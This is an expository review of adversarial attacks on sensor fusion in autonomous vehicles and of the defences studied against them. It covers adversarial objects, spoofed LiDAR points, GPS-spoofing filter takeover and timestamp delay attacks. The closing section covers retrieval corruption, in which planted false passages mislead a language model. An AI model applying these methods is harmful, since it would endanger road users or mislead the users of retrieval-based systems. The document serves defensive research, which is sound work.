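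The researchers drove a car with all three sensors towards the hidden car and measured recall, the share of frames in which the software detected it.

| | LiDAR | Camera | Radar | At least one sensor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without boards (343 frames) | 0.97 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| With boards (351 frames) | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.00 | 0.10 |

No sensor detected the car from more than 15 metres away. Within 10 metres, at least one sensor detected it in 24% of frames. When the researchers fed these results into Apollo's planning software, a collision occurred in both test scenes. Tracking software usually accepts an object only after several detections in a short period, so it can dismiss a few isolated ones as false alarms. The conditions favoured the attacker, who knew the perception software and had chosen and simulated the locations in advance. The speed tests went no higher than 20 miles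 per hour.

Zhu and colleagues also compared their boards with an earlier attack that puts an object shaped to fool the sensors on the car's roof. In 100 KITTI scenes with simulated radar, the roof object reduced camera recall to 0.01 and LiDAR recall to 0.51 but did not affect radar. The fusion rule accepted a detection from any one sensor, so radar kept the roof object from ever hiding the car. The boards, which were designed to fool radar as well, hid the car in 94% of scenes.

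### How much of the damage comes from the camera

An attack that misleads two sensors may depend more on one than the other. Tu, Li and colleagues (2021) measured each sensor's contribution in *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of Multi-sensor Perception Systems in Self Driving*. For each dataset, they designed a single roof object to work on any car and tested it against a detector that combines camera and LiDAR features. They added the object digitally to both sensors' data in every test, but optimised it against the camera part of the network, the LiDAR part or both. The table shows how often the object hid the car beneath it or made the detector report a car that did not exist. Xenith is a larger dataset that the team collected in North American cities.

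| Part of the network under attack | KITTI | Xenith |
|---|---|---|
| None (random shape and colours) | 7.6% | 9.2% |
| LiDAR | 10.1% | 15.3% |
| Camera | 28.4% | 49.6% |
| Both | 34.7% | 49.8% |

The object appeared consistently in both sensors' data, but the attack worked mainly through the image features. On Xenith, optimising the object against LiDAR as well added only 0.2 percentage points.

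A detector that used only LiDAR failed in about 33% of attacks on each of the two datasets, KITTI and Xenith. Adding a camera made the detector much harder to fool through LiDAR, but the camera was itself an easier target. The strongest attack on the fusion model succeeded about as often as the attack on the LiDAR-only detector on KITTI, and considerably more often on Xenith.

Adversarial training helped more here than in the experiments by Wang and colleagues, where it often weakened fusion models. Adversarial training combined with a filter for image features reduced the attack's success rate on Xenith from 49.8% to 10.8%, while average precision on clean data fell only from 84.6% to 84.0%. However, Tu and colleagues trained and tested against the same kind of object, and they warn that the protection may not extend to other kinds.

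The training mainly prevented hidden cars, which fell from 43.2% to 3.6% of attacks. False cars fell only from 11.8% to 7.5%, and many of them appeared far behind the object. Tu and colleagues attribute these partly to how the model combines the sensors. It projects each LiDAR point onto the image and attaches the image features at that spot. A car's roof and a point far down the road can be only a few pixels apart in the image, so features from the roof can be attached to the distant point. The sensors' timing makes this worse, because the camera captures the whole scene at once while the LiDAR scans it as it rotates.

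### False points that match the camera image

Hallyburton, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion Against Black-Box Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles*, made deliberate use of the camera's poor sense of depth. A point X metres to the side, Y metres up and Z metres ahead appears in the image at

u = fX / Z and v = fY / Z,

where f is the camera's focal length. Multiplying X, Y and Z by the same number leaves u and v unchanged. For example, a point 2 metres to the right and 20 metres ahead appears at the same place as one 4 metres to the right and 40 metres ahead, if their heights are also in proportion.

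Suppose that the camera sees a real car 20 metres away and an attacker adds false LiDAR points further along the same line of sight. The points fall on the car in the image, so the software can take them for part of that car. The attacker has compromised only the LiDAR, but has changed the measured distance, which the camera hardly measures. As in the hidden attacks on power grids, the false data do not change the result of the consistency check. The car's apparent size gives some indication of its distance, but this did not prevent the attack in the experiments.

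Points in arbitrary places were much less effective, so fusion worked as intended against them. Three of the fusion models usually accepted them in less than 5% of trials. A fourth accepted them more often, but nearly 40% of its detections on KITTI were false even without an attack.

When the researchers placed the false points in line with real cars, all the models were vulnerable. In over 75 million simulated attacks on seven detectors, they could create a false car near almost every real car between 15 and 60 metres away, although one fusion model resisted somewhat better beyond 40 metres. In one example, 20 false points made the detector report a car at the false position, despite 238 real points on the car. These figures describe a persistent attacker, because a car counted as vulnerable if any tested combination of distance and number of points worked. A single attempt would succeed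 less often.

This attacker needs to know only roughly where another car is, and nothing about the perception software. Hallyburton and colleagues also produced false points at controlled distances in a real LiDAR, but the sensor and the attacking device were both stationary, so they did not show that an attacker could keep the signal aimed at a moving vehicle.

Two existing defences look for physical contradictions within the LiDAR data. CARLO rejects an object if many laser pulses seem to pass through it. It missed more than 99% of the successful attacks on fusion models, because a real car blocks the pulses that would otherwise pass through a false object behind it. Shadow-Catcher checks whether an object casts the expected laser shadow, an area with no returns. The researchers' reconstruction of Shadow-Catcher missed 58 to 91% of the attacks on fusion models and rejected 64 to 97% of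 real objects. Radar would provide a separate measurement of distance, but none of the models in the study used it.

### Two separate signals that match

An attacker could also fake an object by sending the camera and the LiDAR separate false signals that describe it. *Cross-Modal Phantom* (Khan and Hasan, April 2026) examines this possibility. Its target uses early fusion, so the combined data look like a real object if the false LiDAR points fall exactly on the false camera image.

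Khan and Hasan edited recorded data rather than attacking working sensors. In each of 400 KITTI scenes, they pasted a car or a pedestrian into the image and added matching LiDAR points 20 to 40 metres ahead. The model accepted 176 of the 200 cars and 166 of the 200 pedestrians, or 342 objects in total (85.5%).

This result does not show how much the agreement between the sensors contributed. The false objects were realistic cars and pedestrians from other KITTI scenes, and any good detector should find most of them. Khan and Hasan report no test in which they changed only the image or only the LiDAR data, or put the false object in different positions in each. Their detection network, PointPillars, is also widely used with LiDAR alone, and Hallyburton and colleagues had already fooled that version with false LiDAR points. The LiDAR points may therefore account for most of the 85.5%.

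The experiment also leaves out the hardest part of the attack, which is getting both false signals to arrive within the short period in which the software combines its readings and keeping them aligned as the car moves. The LiDAR used for KITTI rotates once in about a tenth of a second, during which a car going 20 metres per second travels 2 metres. The attacker must also estimate the relative positions of the car's sensors. Cao and colleagues chose a single physical object partly to avoid this problem, and Zhu and colleagues call synchronising separate attacks on three sensors "almost mission impossible". Khan and Hasan acknowledge the difficulty and leave a physical test to future work.

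### Checks across sensors and across time

Most of the perception software that these attacks target has no separate consistency check. The obvious defense is to add one, either across sensors or across time.

*PhyScout* (Xu, Deng and colleagues, 2024) combines both in a system that looks for false sensor signals in real time. Medam (2026), in *Autonomous Cyber Defense in Connected Vehicles*, says it compares satellite positioning, LiDAR, cameras and inertial sensors. For example, satellite positioning might show a car drifting 3 metres to the left over several seconds while the inertial sensors record no sideways movement and the LiDAR shows a constant distance to the kerb. No real movement fits all these readings, so at least one is false. According to Medam, PhyScout reliably detects false satellite signals when the LiDAR and radar data remain true.

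Medam applies the same principle to radio messages between vehicles. If a message says that a car ahead is braking, the receiving car checks for it with its own LiDAR, radar and cameras. The paper presents a design without experiments, and acknowledges that the design can accept a false message if the attacker also falsifies the sensors used to verify it. Medam suggests adding hardware that proves nobody has altered a sensor's output, or more sensors that an attacker would have to compromise by different means. The hardware proof would not stop the attacks in this section's experiments, because they change what the sensor receives and leave its output unaltered. The cone and the boards change the scene, and false laser pulses reach the LiDAR before it takes its measurement.

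Checks across time can work with a single sensor. PercepGuard, the system in *That Person Moves Like A Car*, compares an object's label with its movement and raises an alarm if, for instance, something labelled as a person moves like a car. It detected 99% of attacks by attackers who knew the defence, with a false-alarm rate of 5%. *ADoPT* (2023) compares raw LiDAR points rather than finished detections over time, because processing can lose small objects such as pedestrians and cyclists.

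A system can check an object's label and movement only if it detects the object. In the simulated drives by Cao and colleagues, neither the camera network nor the LiDAR network detected the cone in any frame, so there was no label or track to check. The two networks' outputs also matched, since both indicated a clear road. A false object can also pass a check across time if the attacker makes it move plausibly from one frame to the next.

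Cross-sensor checks therefore need at least one uncorrupted source that measures the quantity under attack, much as a power grid needs protected meters. In PhyScout, uncorrupted LiDAR data can expose a false satellite position. In the attack by Hallyburton and colleagues, the camera data are also uncorrupted but contain too little distance information to expose the false LiDAR points.

### What determines the cost of agreement

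The number of sensors an attacker must mislead depends on the fusion rule and on the attacker's aim. For three sensors that each report whether an object is present, the numbers are:

| The system accepts an object if | Sensors to mislead to hide a real object | Sensors to mislead to create a false one |
|---|---|---|
| Any one sensor reports it | 3 | 1 |
| Two of three report it | 2 | 2 |
| All three report it | 1 | 3 |

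Zhu and colleagues used the first rule, which makes hiding a car as difficult as possible but would let an attacker create a false car through a single sensor. The counts also don't measure the effort an attack takes, because one action can mislead several sensors if they have something in common.

Some sensors, such as two cameras, work on the same physical principle. Camera and LiDAR differ more, but both respond to an object's shape, and Cao and colleagues exploited this. Radar works at much longer wavelengths, and the roof object did not affect it. The boards needed an additional property to deceive radar, but the attacker did not need a third device. Each new kind of sensor restricts the attacker's design but does not necessarily require a separate attack.

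Sensors may also share a **location**. Those on a car view the road ahead from almost the same place, so one small object can affect them all. Cao and colleagues suggest adding cameras and LiDAR units with very different viewing angles, but have not tested this. In Medam's design, a roadside computer compares reports from several vehicles. It accepts a suspicious warning if at least one independent vehicle confirms the hazard, so an attacker who controls two vehicles could supply both the warning and the confirmation.

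If the sensors share a clock and the software combines only readings taken at nearly the same moment, an attacker who sends separate signals to different sensors has to time them more precisely. Tighter synchronization would also reduce the mismatches between LiDAR and camera that Tu and colleagues describe. A shared clock does not help against a physical object, because every sensor already observes it at the same time.

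The last common weakness is a processing step. When a model attaches image features to LiDAR points, every later step depends on that match being correct. The attacks that place false points behind real cars and those that create distant false detections both exploit this. A model can also rely so heavily on one sensor that the others hardly matter. Zhu and colleagues estimated each sensor's share of the influence by changing the boards' position, colour and angle separately and measuring the effect on the fused result. These shares are approximate, since the three changes may not be equally strong.

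| Fusion model | LiDAR | Camera | Radar |
|---|---|---|---|
| WBFusion (late fusion) | 37% | 35% | 28% |
| BEVFusion (feature-level) | 81% | 19% | not used |
| RadarNet (feature-level) | 90% | not used | 10% |
| HD-FPNet (one sensor guides the others) | 19% | 72% | 9% |
| RRPN (one sensor guides the other) | not used | 1% | 99% |

The three sensors had similar influence only in the late-fusion model. RRPN uses radar to decide where in the image to look for objects, so an attacker who hides a car from the radar may not need to attack the camera.

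## Experiments: attacks that build up over time

A self-driving car's software estimates the car's position by carrying the last estimate forward and correcting it with each new sensor reading. An error in one estimate therefore carries into the estimate used to check the next reading, and an attacker can exploit this by adding small errors that each pass the check. An attacker can also exploit timing, because sensor fusion treats the readings it combines as simultaneous.

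### How a Kalman filter corrects its estimate

The Kalman filter is the most common way to combine position readings over time. Shen, Won and colleagues (2020), in *Drift with Devil*, found it in 14 of 18 papers on localisation by sensor fusion from leading robotics conferences in 2018 and 2019. The filter stores an estimate together with its variance, the square of its typical error. For a position along a single line, it repeats three steps:

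1. It predicts the new position x from the previous estimate and the measured motion. The variance grows to P, because the motion measurement has errors of its own.
2. It compares the prediction with a new reading z by calculating the difference z − x.
3. It corrects the prediction by a fraction K of that difference, so the new estimate is x + K(z − x). This fraction, the gain, is K = P / (P + R), where R is the variance of the reading. The filter's variance then falls to (1 − K)P.

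A gain near 0 leaves the prediction almost unchanged, and a gain near 1 almost replaces it with the reading. To keep out very bad readings, most systems add a chi-squared test before the third step. It discards a reading if

(z − x)² / (P + R) > 3.841.

If the noise is normally distributed and the variances are correct, 5% of untampered readings exceed this threshold. The test resembles the residual test for power grids, but it compares a reading with a prediction based on past data instead of with readings from other meters.

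Suppose that the readings have a variance of 0.01, which means a typical error of 10 centimetres. The largest false reading that passes the test depends on the filter's own variance:

| Filter's variance P | Gain K | Largest accepted error | Resulting shift of the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0025 | 0.2 | 0.22 m | 0.04 m |
| 0.04 | 0.8 | 0.44 m | 0.35 m |

The uncertain filter accepts an error twice as large, and its estimate moves eight times as far. Its variance then falls from 0.04 to 0.008. The formula for the new variance contains R but not the reading, so a false reading reduces the filter's uncertainty as much as a true one would.

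This confidence can shut out the next true reading. If LiDAR now reports the correct position, also with a variance of 0.01, the test accepts a difference of at most √(3.841 × 0.018) = 0.26 metres. The estimate is 0.35 metres off, so the filter discards the LiDAR reading. The filter that started with a variance of 0.0025 is only 0.04 metres off and accepts it, and five such readings would halve the error. (These figures leave out the small variance that each prediction adds.)

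### A false satellite signal that takes over

Shen and colleagues examined whether sensor fusion protects a car against false satellite signals. They chose the localiser in Baidu's Apollo system, which robotaxis in China were using at the time. Every second, the localiser received one satellite position, five positions from software that matched LiDAR scans to a map, and 200 inertial measurements. Its developers had reported an average error of about 5 centimetres.

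The attacker follows the car and makes its satellite receiver report a position to one side of the true one. If the localiser shifts its estimate to the right, the car steers left to return to the supposed centre of the lane. On a local road, a shift of 0.9 metres is enough to take the car off the road, and 2.4 metres puts it in the opposite lane.

For each ten-second stretch of a four-minute recording from Sunnyvale, California, the researchers first searched for the series of false positions that such an attacker could use to move the estimate furthest. In 71% of cases even the strongest series moved it by less than 50 centimetres, because the LiDAR positions kept pulling it back. On artificial data without noise, the shift never exceeded 8 centimetres.

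In 14% of cases, however, the estimate moved by more than 2 metres, and the error grew exponentially. The false satellite positions dominated the filter, which then rejected the true LiDAR positions as outliers. Shen and colleagues call this the take-over effect. It tended to occur when the filter's variance was high at the start and the LiDAR software reported high uncertainty, with moderate correlations (0.42 and 0.44). The filter's equations predict the same relationship, as the example above shows.

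An attacker cannot observe the filter's variance or choose when it rises. In FusionRipper, the attack designed by Shen and colleagues, the attacker therefore starts with a constant offset and watches how the car moves. If the car drifts noticeably, which suggests that the filter's variance is high, the attacker rapidly increases the offset. On the Apollo recording, the two stages together drove the estimate off the road in 98% of attempts. Neither stage alone succeeded in more than about 14% of attempts, and random offsets succeeded in about 4%.

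The team tested the attack on six recordings, counting every possible starting moment as one attempt. When the attack could last two minutes, it succeeded in at least 97% of attempts to take the car off the road and at least 91.3% of attempts to put it in the wrong lane. Successful attempts took less than 35 seconds on average.

These rates depend on choosing the best settings for each recording in hindsight, and those settings differed between recordings. When the researchers chose the settings on four recordings and tested them on a fifth, the average rates were 84.2% and 80.7%, so an attacker without hindsight would still usually succeed under the study's conditions.

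### What replayed recordings cannot show

When an attack steers a real car off course, the car's LiDAR scans and inertial readings change, but a replayed recording continues with data from an undisturbed drive. Shen and colleagues partly corrected for this by calculating how the steering would have changed the LiDAR positions and inertial readings. With this correction, the success rates on the Apollo recording fell only slightly, to 97.0% and 93.9%.

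They also ran the complete Apollo system in a simulator, where the car left its lane and hit a road barrier in one scenario and a stop sign in the other. Both methods simplify the problem. The calculation ignored changes in the raw scans and in tyre grip, while the simulator used an artificial model of LiDAR noise, even though the filter's vulnerability comes from real noise.

Five of the six recordings came without the map that the LiDAR software needed, so the researchers gave the software the true positions instead. This probably made the attack harder. Other assumptions favoured the attacker. The researchers wrote the false positions directly into the data, and assumed that the receiver would report its usual uncertainty and that the attacker could track the car to within a few centimetres. With three times the expected position error, the success rates dropped to 84.3% and 74.2%.

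Shen and colleagues did not transmit false signals to a moving car, so their results do not show how long an attacker on a real road could keep control of the receiver. In the survey *How Sensor Attacks Disrupt Autonomous Vehicles*, Zhang, Luo and colleagues consider this need for continuous spoofing the main bottleneck. The results also describe one company's software in 2020. Shen and colleagues had no access to other companies' localisers, so they tested two public filters for general robotics. FusionRipper defeated both almost every time, but these filters were so inaccurate that random offsets also took them off the road in more than 95% of attempts.

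Comparable evidence is scarce. Zhang and colleagues reviewed 59 attacks on object detection or localisation, only four of which had been evaluated against a system with sensor fusion.

### Dominant sensors in attitude estimates

The take-over effect is one case of a broader weakness, in which a single sensor largely determines the fused result. Xiao and colleagues report a similar finding by Nashimoto and colleagues for systems that combine a gyroscope, an accelerometer and a magnetometer to estimate attitude, the tilt and heading of a device such as a drone. An attacker could steer the fused attitude by falsifying only the dominant sensor, even though the other two still gave correct readings.

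In a Kalman filter, a sensor dominates when its readings have a high gain and the other sensors' readings have a low gain or fail the outlier test. Dominance can change during operation, as it did in Apollo. Xiao and colleagues link Apollo's vulnerable periods to uncertainty in both the LiDAR and the inertial measurements. In the original analysis, though, the important factors were the uncertainty of the LiDAR and of the filter itself, and the inertial readings had no significant correlation with take-over.

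### Delaying a sensor without changing its data

Each sensor message in a car carries a time stamp, and the fusion software combines the camera image and LiDAR scan whose stamps are closest. *Temporal Misalignment Attacks against Multimodal Perception in Autonomous Driving* (Shahriar, Al Barat and colleagues, 2025) describes DejaVu, an attack that makes the software combine genuine images and scans from different moments. The attacker can disturb the sensors' shared clocks, change the time stamps, or impersonate a sensor and resend its old messages with new stamps. All three methods require access to the car's internal network.

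The researchers delayed the camera, the LiDAR or both by one to five frames and tested two object detectors. The table gives average precision, on a scale from 0 to 100, for a one-frame delay.

| Delayed sensor | MVXNet, cars (KITTI) | BEVFusion, cars (nuScenes) | BEVFusion, all objects (nuScenes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.1 | 88.8 | 68.4 |
| Camera | 84.1 | 82.2 | 57.6 |
| LiDAR | 9.7 | 30.5 | 48.6 |
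| Both | 9.7 | 9.6 | 24.8 |

MVXNet's score fell from 84.1 to 9.7, a loss of 88.5%, because the detector found the cars where they had been a tenth of a second earlier. Disagreement between the sensors does not explain the fall, since MVXNet scored 9.7 even when both sensors were one frame late and agreed with each other. If a car approaches a parked vehicle at 10 metres per second, the vehicle's apparent position changes by 1 metre in a tenth of a second. A box 4 metres long then overlaps the correct box by 3 metres out of a combined length of 5, or 60%, which is less than the 70% required by a common rule for cars on KITTI.

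The experiment does show that the current camera image helped little when the LiDAR was late. It added nothing to MVXNet's score, but it raised BEVFusion's score for cars from 9.6 to 30.5. BEVFusion's scores barely changed when the delay increased from one frame to five, which is surprising because older data should match the scene less well. Shahriar and colleagues do not explain this.

A tracker, which follows objects from frame to frame, depended on the camera instead. Its accuracy score for cars fell 73%, from 82.1 to 22.1, when the camera was three frames late, but only to 81.3 when the LiDAR was three frames late. Delaying both sensors by five frames kept the images and scans matched and in order, and the score was 80.9, so the test apparently did not penalise a tracker for describing the scene half a second late. The score fell to 32.4 when each sensor's delay varied at random between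 zero and five frames, which left the images and scans mismatched and out of order.

For the hardware test, the team connected three small computers through the type of Ethernet that cars use. One sent recorded camera images, another sent LiDAR scans, and the third combined them. When the attacker moved the LiDAR time stamps forward by five seconds, the third computer combined images and scans from different moments. The test showed that standard software accepts false time stamps, but the researchers did not measure the effect on a detector.

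Shahriar and colleagues also attacked Autoware in a simulator by sending old LiDAR scans with new time stamps. In one drive the car did not detect an oncoming truck and collided with it, and in another it braked for a vehicle that had already passed. The old scans also disrupted the car's position estimate until the car hit the kerb. These are single demonstrations without success rates, and the researchers did not test a physical vehicle.

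### Checks on the whole path

One possible defence against slow drift is to examine a series of readings together. Many anomaly detectors learn what normal series look like and reject anything else. Fang, Blum and colleagues (2025), in *Cyber Security of Sensor Systems for State Sequence Estimation*, point out that these detectors accept any plausible path, even a false one. If an attacker reports a genuine route shifted by several kilometres, every turn and change of speed still looks normal.

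Their own method also checks whether the readings follow the actual path. It uses previously accepted readings to predict what an honest sensor should report next, and rejects any report too far from the prediction. An attacker who knows this can place many false reports just inside the limit, all on the same side. A second check therefore limits how many reports may fall within each narrow range of values. For example, if noise in honest sensors would rarely put more than three reports in a range and ten arrive there, the method discards seven.

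Fang and colleagues tested the method on a simulated vehicle with 50 similar position sensors. When 40 of them reported unrelated false routes, the first check alone performed as well as an estimator given the list of honest sensors. The researchers then worked out the most damaging attack on each version of the defence. The table shows each error relative to the error with 50 honest sensors and no checks.

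| Defence | Error without an attack | Error under the worst attack on 40 sensors |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction check only | 1.0 | 37 |
| Both checks, loose limits | 1.8 | 20 |
| Both checks, medium limits | 2.3 | 8 |
| Both checks, strict limits | 3.2 | 4 |

Stricter limits reduce the damage but discard more honest readings. Because the method starts from an honest history, it can withstand false reports from a majority of the sensors, which no vote can do. The history is an extra source that the attacker has not compromised, but it becomes less useful as false readings enter it. With the medium limits, an attack that always pushed in the same direction had about three times as much effect after 300,000 steps as after 150. At the 1,000 readings per second that Fang and colleagues used in another test, 300,000 steps take only five minutes.

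The method would be harder to use in a car with only two or three sources of position, too few to reveal an unusual cluster. A Kalman filter already compares each reading with a prediction, and FusionRipper succeeded because the filter's tolerance grew with its uncertainty. A fixed tolerance would remove that opportunity but would also reject more genuine readings in poor conditions, when the filter most needs them.

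### Independent sources of position

Shen and colleagues suggest checking the localiser against camera-based lane detection. FusionRipper causes harm by moving the car out of its lane, and a camera can detect this without satellite signals or a map. In 2020, Apollo used lane detection only to calibrate its cameras, and Autoware did not use it at all.

An adaptive attacker who leaves the camera alone would have to keep the car within its lane to avoid detection, so neither attack in the study would work. The attacker could still falsify the car's position along the road, because lane markings look much the same from one metre to the next. The attacker could also target the camera, since altered road markings can mislead lane detection. The check must allow for deliberate lane changes and worn markings, and an attacker could exploit each allowance. Shen and colleagues have not measured how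 often the check would miss an attack or raise a false alarm.

Even perfect detection would leave the car without a reliable position, so it might have to stop in a motorway lane because it could not locate the hard shoulder. An independent source such as the camera protects the car better if it can overrule the filter from outside. If the camera's position were fed into the filter, the camera would be one more source that the filter could reject during a take-over.

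### Authenticated time stamps

To defend against DejaVu, Shahriar and colleagues propose that each sensor add a cryptographic signature to its data and time stamp, along with a number that increases with every message. They have not tested this, but because of how signatures work, an attacker who sends an old scan with a new time stamp cannot produce a valid signature for the combination. If the attacker sends the old message unchanged, the receiver can tell from its number that it is a repeat.

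Signatures do not help if the attacker controls the sensor's computer, because that computer can sign false time stamps. They also fail if the attacker disturbs the shared clock, since an uncompromised sensor then signs the wrong time. Shahriar and colleagues therefore recommend comparing several clocks, such as the network's clock, satellite time and a clock inside each device, so that an attacker would have to shift most of them together. Satellite navigation has a similar weakness. Authentication would stop an attacker from inventing signals, but not from recording genuine ones and retransmitting them later.

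The system can also check the timing against the car's movement. If the inertial sensors register a turn, the camera image and the LiDAR scan should both rotate at the same moment. An adaptive attacker would keep the delay below the check's tolerance, so the tolerance has to be much shorter than one frame. At 20 metres per second, even a delay of 20 milliseconds shifts the scene by 40 centimetres. An attacker could also introduce the delay while the car is stationary or driving steadily along a featureless road, when its movement gives the check little to compare.

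## Proven guarantees for trained models, from sensor fusion to text retrieval

Experiments can prove that a model is vulnerable but not that it is robust, because an untried attack may succeed. Certified robustness relies on a certificate, which is a proof that no attack within a set budget can succeed. Each certificate applies to one model and one input.

The guarantee means that the attacks it covers cannot change the model's answer, but that answer may still be wrong. Researchers therefore report certified accuracy, the share of test inputs on which the model's answer is correct and provably stays the same under any covered attack. Certified accuracy is a lower bound on the model's accuracy under the worst such attack, and its accuracy under the strongest known attack is an upper bound.

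### How randomised smoothing works

Proving guarantees directly for a network with millions of weights is hard. Randomised smoothing avoids this by running the network on many randomly altered copies of the input and outputting the most common answer. The guarantee applies to the result of this vote and requires no analysis of the weights.

Suppose the system adds normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ to every number in an image, and a share v of the noisy copies gives the answer "van". An attacker who changes the image by a distance δ (the square root of the sum of the squared changes) shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies by δ. The old and new clouds overlap, and the network gives the same answer to any copy that could come from either. The share therefore cannot fall arbitrarily far. Delattre, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations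 via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing*, give its lowest possible value as

Φ(Φ⁻¹(v) − δ/σ),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. The answer keeps its majority as long as δ is less than σΦ⁻¹(v). With σ = 0.5, the certified distance is 0.64 if 90% of the copies agree and 1.16 if 99% agree.

The formula assumes the worst-case network with the same v, so a real network may withstand larger changes than the formula certifies. The system estimates v from a limited number of copies, so the certificate holds only with a stated confidence, such as 95% or 99%. More noise extends the certified distance for a given v but makes the copies harder to recognise.

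### MMCert: a separate budget for each modality

Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024) presented MMCert, which they call the first certified defence for models with several modalities. MMCert makes copies of an input that each keep a small random sample of every modality and hide the rest, rather than adding noise. In one test on recognising emotions from video clips with sound, each copy kept 5 of a clip's 108 image frames and 1,000 of its 79,380 audio frames.

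A copy that happens to contain none of the attacker's changes gives the same answer as before. Let q be the probability of drawing such a copy. The attack then affects at most a share 1 − q of the votes, and each affected vote can move from the leading answer to its closest rival. Apart from a small rounding term, the answer is safe if its lead is at least

2(1 − q).

If the attacker changes eight frames in each modality, a copy contains none of the changed images with probability 0.68 and none of the changed sound with probability 0.90. The probability q that it contains no changed frames at all is therefore about 0.61, so the leading answer must be ahead by 78 percentage points to be certified. MMCert certified correct answers for more than 40% of the clips against an attack of this size. An older method, which draws a single sample from all the frames pooled together, certified none.

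Part of this difference comes from the number of copies that vote on each clip. The older method kept about 4% of both modalities, which by the same formula requires a lead of 92 points. Both methods used only 100 copies per clip, and at the chosen confidence level, even a unanimous vote of 100 is not enough to prove a lead of 90 points. MMCert's certified accuracy also fell to zero at ten changed frames per modality, where the required lead is 93 points. With more copies, each method might have certified some clips in these cases.

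The budget is a more serious limitation, because eight audio frames are only about 0.01% of the recording. An attacker who controls the microphone can change every frame, which affects every copy, reduces q to zero and leaves no guarantee. MMCert therefore protects against small changes scattered over all the channels, but not against one fully compromised channel.

### COMMIT: turning and moving a car

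*COMMIT* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2024) defines the attacker's budget in physical terms. The attacker may turn the car ahead by up to 30 degrees, or place it anywhere between 10 and 15 metres away. The camera and the LiDAR both record this physical change, and the certificate covers whether the detector still finds the car.

For rotations, COMMIT divides the range into 600 steps of 0.1 degrees and runs the detector on 1,000 noisy copies at each step. Because the outputs are numbers, such as confidence scores and box coordinates, it takes their median instead of a majority vote. It then has to cover the angles between the steps. If the image changes by at most Mₓ and the LiDAR points by at most Mₚ between an angle and the nearest step, the combined change is

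√(Mₓ²/σₓ² + Mₚ²/σₚ²),

where σₓ and σₚ are the noise levels for the two sensors. This takes the place of δ/σ in ordinary smoothing. The proof assumes that within so small a step the change is largest at the ends, which the researchers checked by experiment but did not prove.

They tested two fusion models and two single-sensor models in 62 simulated scenes for each kind of movement. All four found the car in every unaltered scene. Each cell in the table shows the share of scenes with a certified detection (confidence of at least 0.8), followed by the share with a certified accurate box (overlap of at least half with the true box).

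| Model | Sensors | Turned up to 20° | Turned up to 30° | Moved within 10–15 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MonoCon | Camera | 76% / 0% | 76% / 0% | 27% / 0% |
| SECOND | LiDAR | 0% / 100% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |
| CLOCs | Both | 50% / 69% | 50% / 53% | 61% / 48% |
| FocalsConv | Both | 100% / 0% | 100% / 0% | 0% / 0% |

Fusion clearly helped when the car changed its distance. In that case, CLOCs did better than either single sensor on both measures. CLOCs was also the only model with certified accurate boxes for rotations of up to 30 degrees. But for rotations of up to 20 degrees, LiDAR alone had accurate boxes in every scene, and the camera alone had more certified detections than CLOCs. FocalsConv did worse than the camera alone when the car moved. Huang and colleagues suspect FocalsConv depends too heavily on image features.

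A zero in the table means that no guarantee was proven, but an attack may still fail. When the car moved between 10 and 12 metres, FocalsConv had no certified accurate boxes, yet its boxes stayed accurate in all scenes under the researchers' attack. The same kind of attack did reduce the detections from LiDAR to zero, however, so LiDAR's failure to reach a confidence of 0.8 was real.

### Why two certificates do not make one

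Separate certificates for a system's images and text do not protect it against an attacker who changes both. Suppose 80% of the copies support an answer, and the permitted change to either input can shift that share by at most 20 points. Either attack alone leaves at least 60% support, but both together might leave only 40%. Delattre and colleagues prove that separate guarantees do not combine in general and derive a single bound for attacks on both inputs.

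The tests used LLaVA-Guard, a model that judges whether an image and its text are harmful. The 400 test pairs were memes whose image and text the model judged harmful only in combination. To make a pair look safe, the attacker could add a few tokens (words or word fragments) to the end of the text and change the image slightly.

Protecting both inputs jointly gave only slightly weaker guarantees than protecting one. The average certified distance for the image was 3.76 with one added token, against 3.99 for an image-only certificate. The joint certificate covered 3.07 added tokens on average, against 3.26 for a text-only certificate. These averages come from the 100 pairs for which at least one method certified anything. When the attacker could edit tokens anywhere in the text, the joint certificate covered only 0.33 tokens on average.

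The system also flagged a pair as harmful if more than about one noisy copy in 22,000 looked harmful. This low threshold makes certificates easier to obtain but also makes harmless pairs more likely to be flagged. Certifying one pair took about 500 seconds on a high-end graphics processor. A sampling method modelled on MMCert certified no pairs, probably because hiding parts of a meme destroys the combination that makes it harmful.

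Delattre and colleagues write that their mathematics also applies to multi-sensor fusion, but they tested it only on memes, similar picture–text pairs and census records. The survey *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) describes certificates for the parts of a model that process individual inputs, but says that certifying fusion and text generation from end to end is still difficult.

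### Retrieved documents as channels

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a chatbot searches a collection of documents for passages that match a question and gives the best matches to a language model, which writes the answer. Each passage is a channel. An attacker who controls a passage can write anything in it, so it is natural to measure the attacker's budget as the number of whole channels they control, k, as in a vote among sensors.

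Ordinary RAG systems tolerate very few false passages. *In RAG We Trust?* (Fasolino, 2026) tested Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, on checking factual claims against retrieved evidence. The model was fooled in 0.4% of cases with no corrupted passage, 35.7% with one, 54.0% with two and 72.0% with three. Because of a counting error, an earlier version of the study presented a run with one corrupted passage as the clean baseline, which hid the effect of the first corrupted passage.

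Besides the retrieved documents, the language model also draws on what it learned in training. *RAGStress* (2026) describes the model's answer as the result of weighing this memory against the documents. According to *With Argus Eyes* (2026), language models tend to favour their memory when outside evidence is mixed, but readily follow coherent evidence that contradicts it. An attacker can therefore exploit this by supplying several false passages that agree with one another.

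### RobustRAG: answering from each passage alone

An ordinary RAG system puts all the passages into one prompt, where a false passage can affect how the model uses the true ones. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) proposed RobustRAG, which has the model answer from each passage separately and then combines the answers, so that one false passage can corrupt only one answer before they are combined.

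For multiple-choice questions, RobustRAG takes a majority vote. Suppose that seven of ten passages support one answer, two support another and one is irrelevant. Replacing a passage can take one vote from the leader and give one to its rival, so it reduces the lead of five by at most two. After two replacements, the leader still wins by at least five to four. After three, it may lose by four to five. In general, the answer is safe if

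lead > 2k.

If all ten passages agreed, the vote would withstand four replacements.

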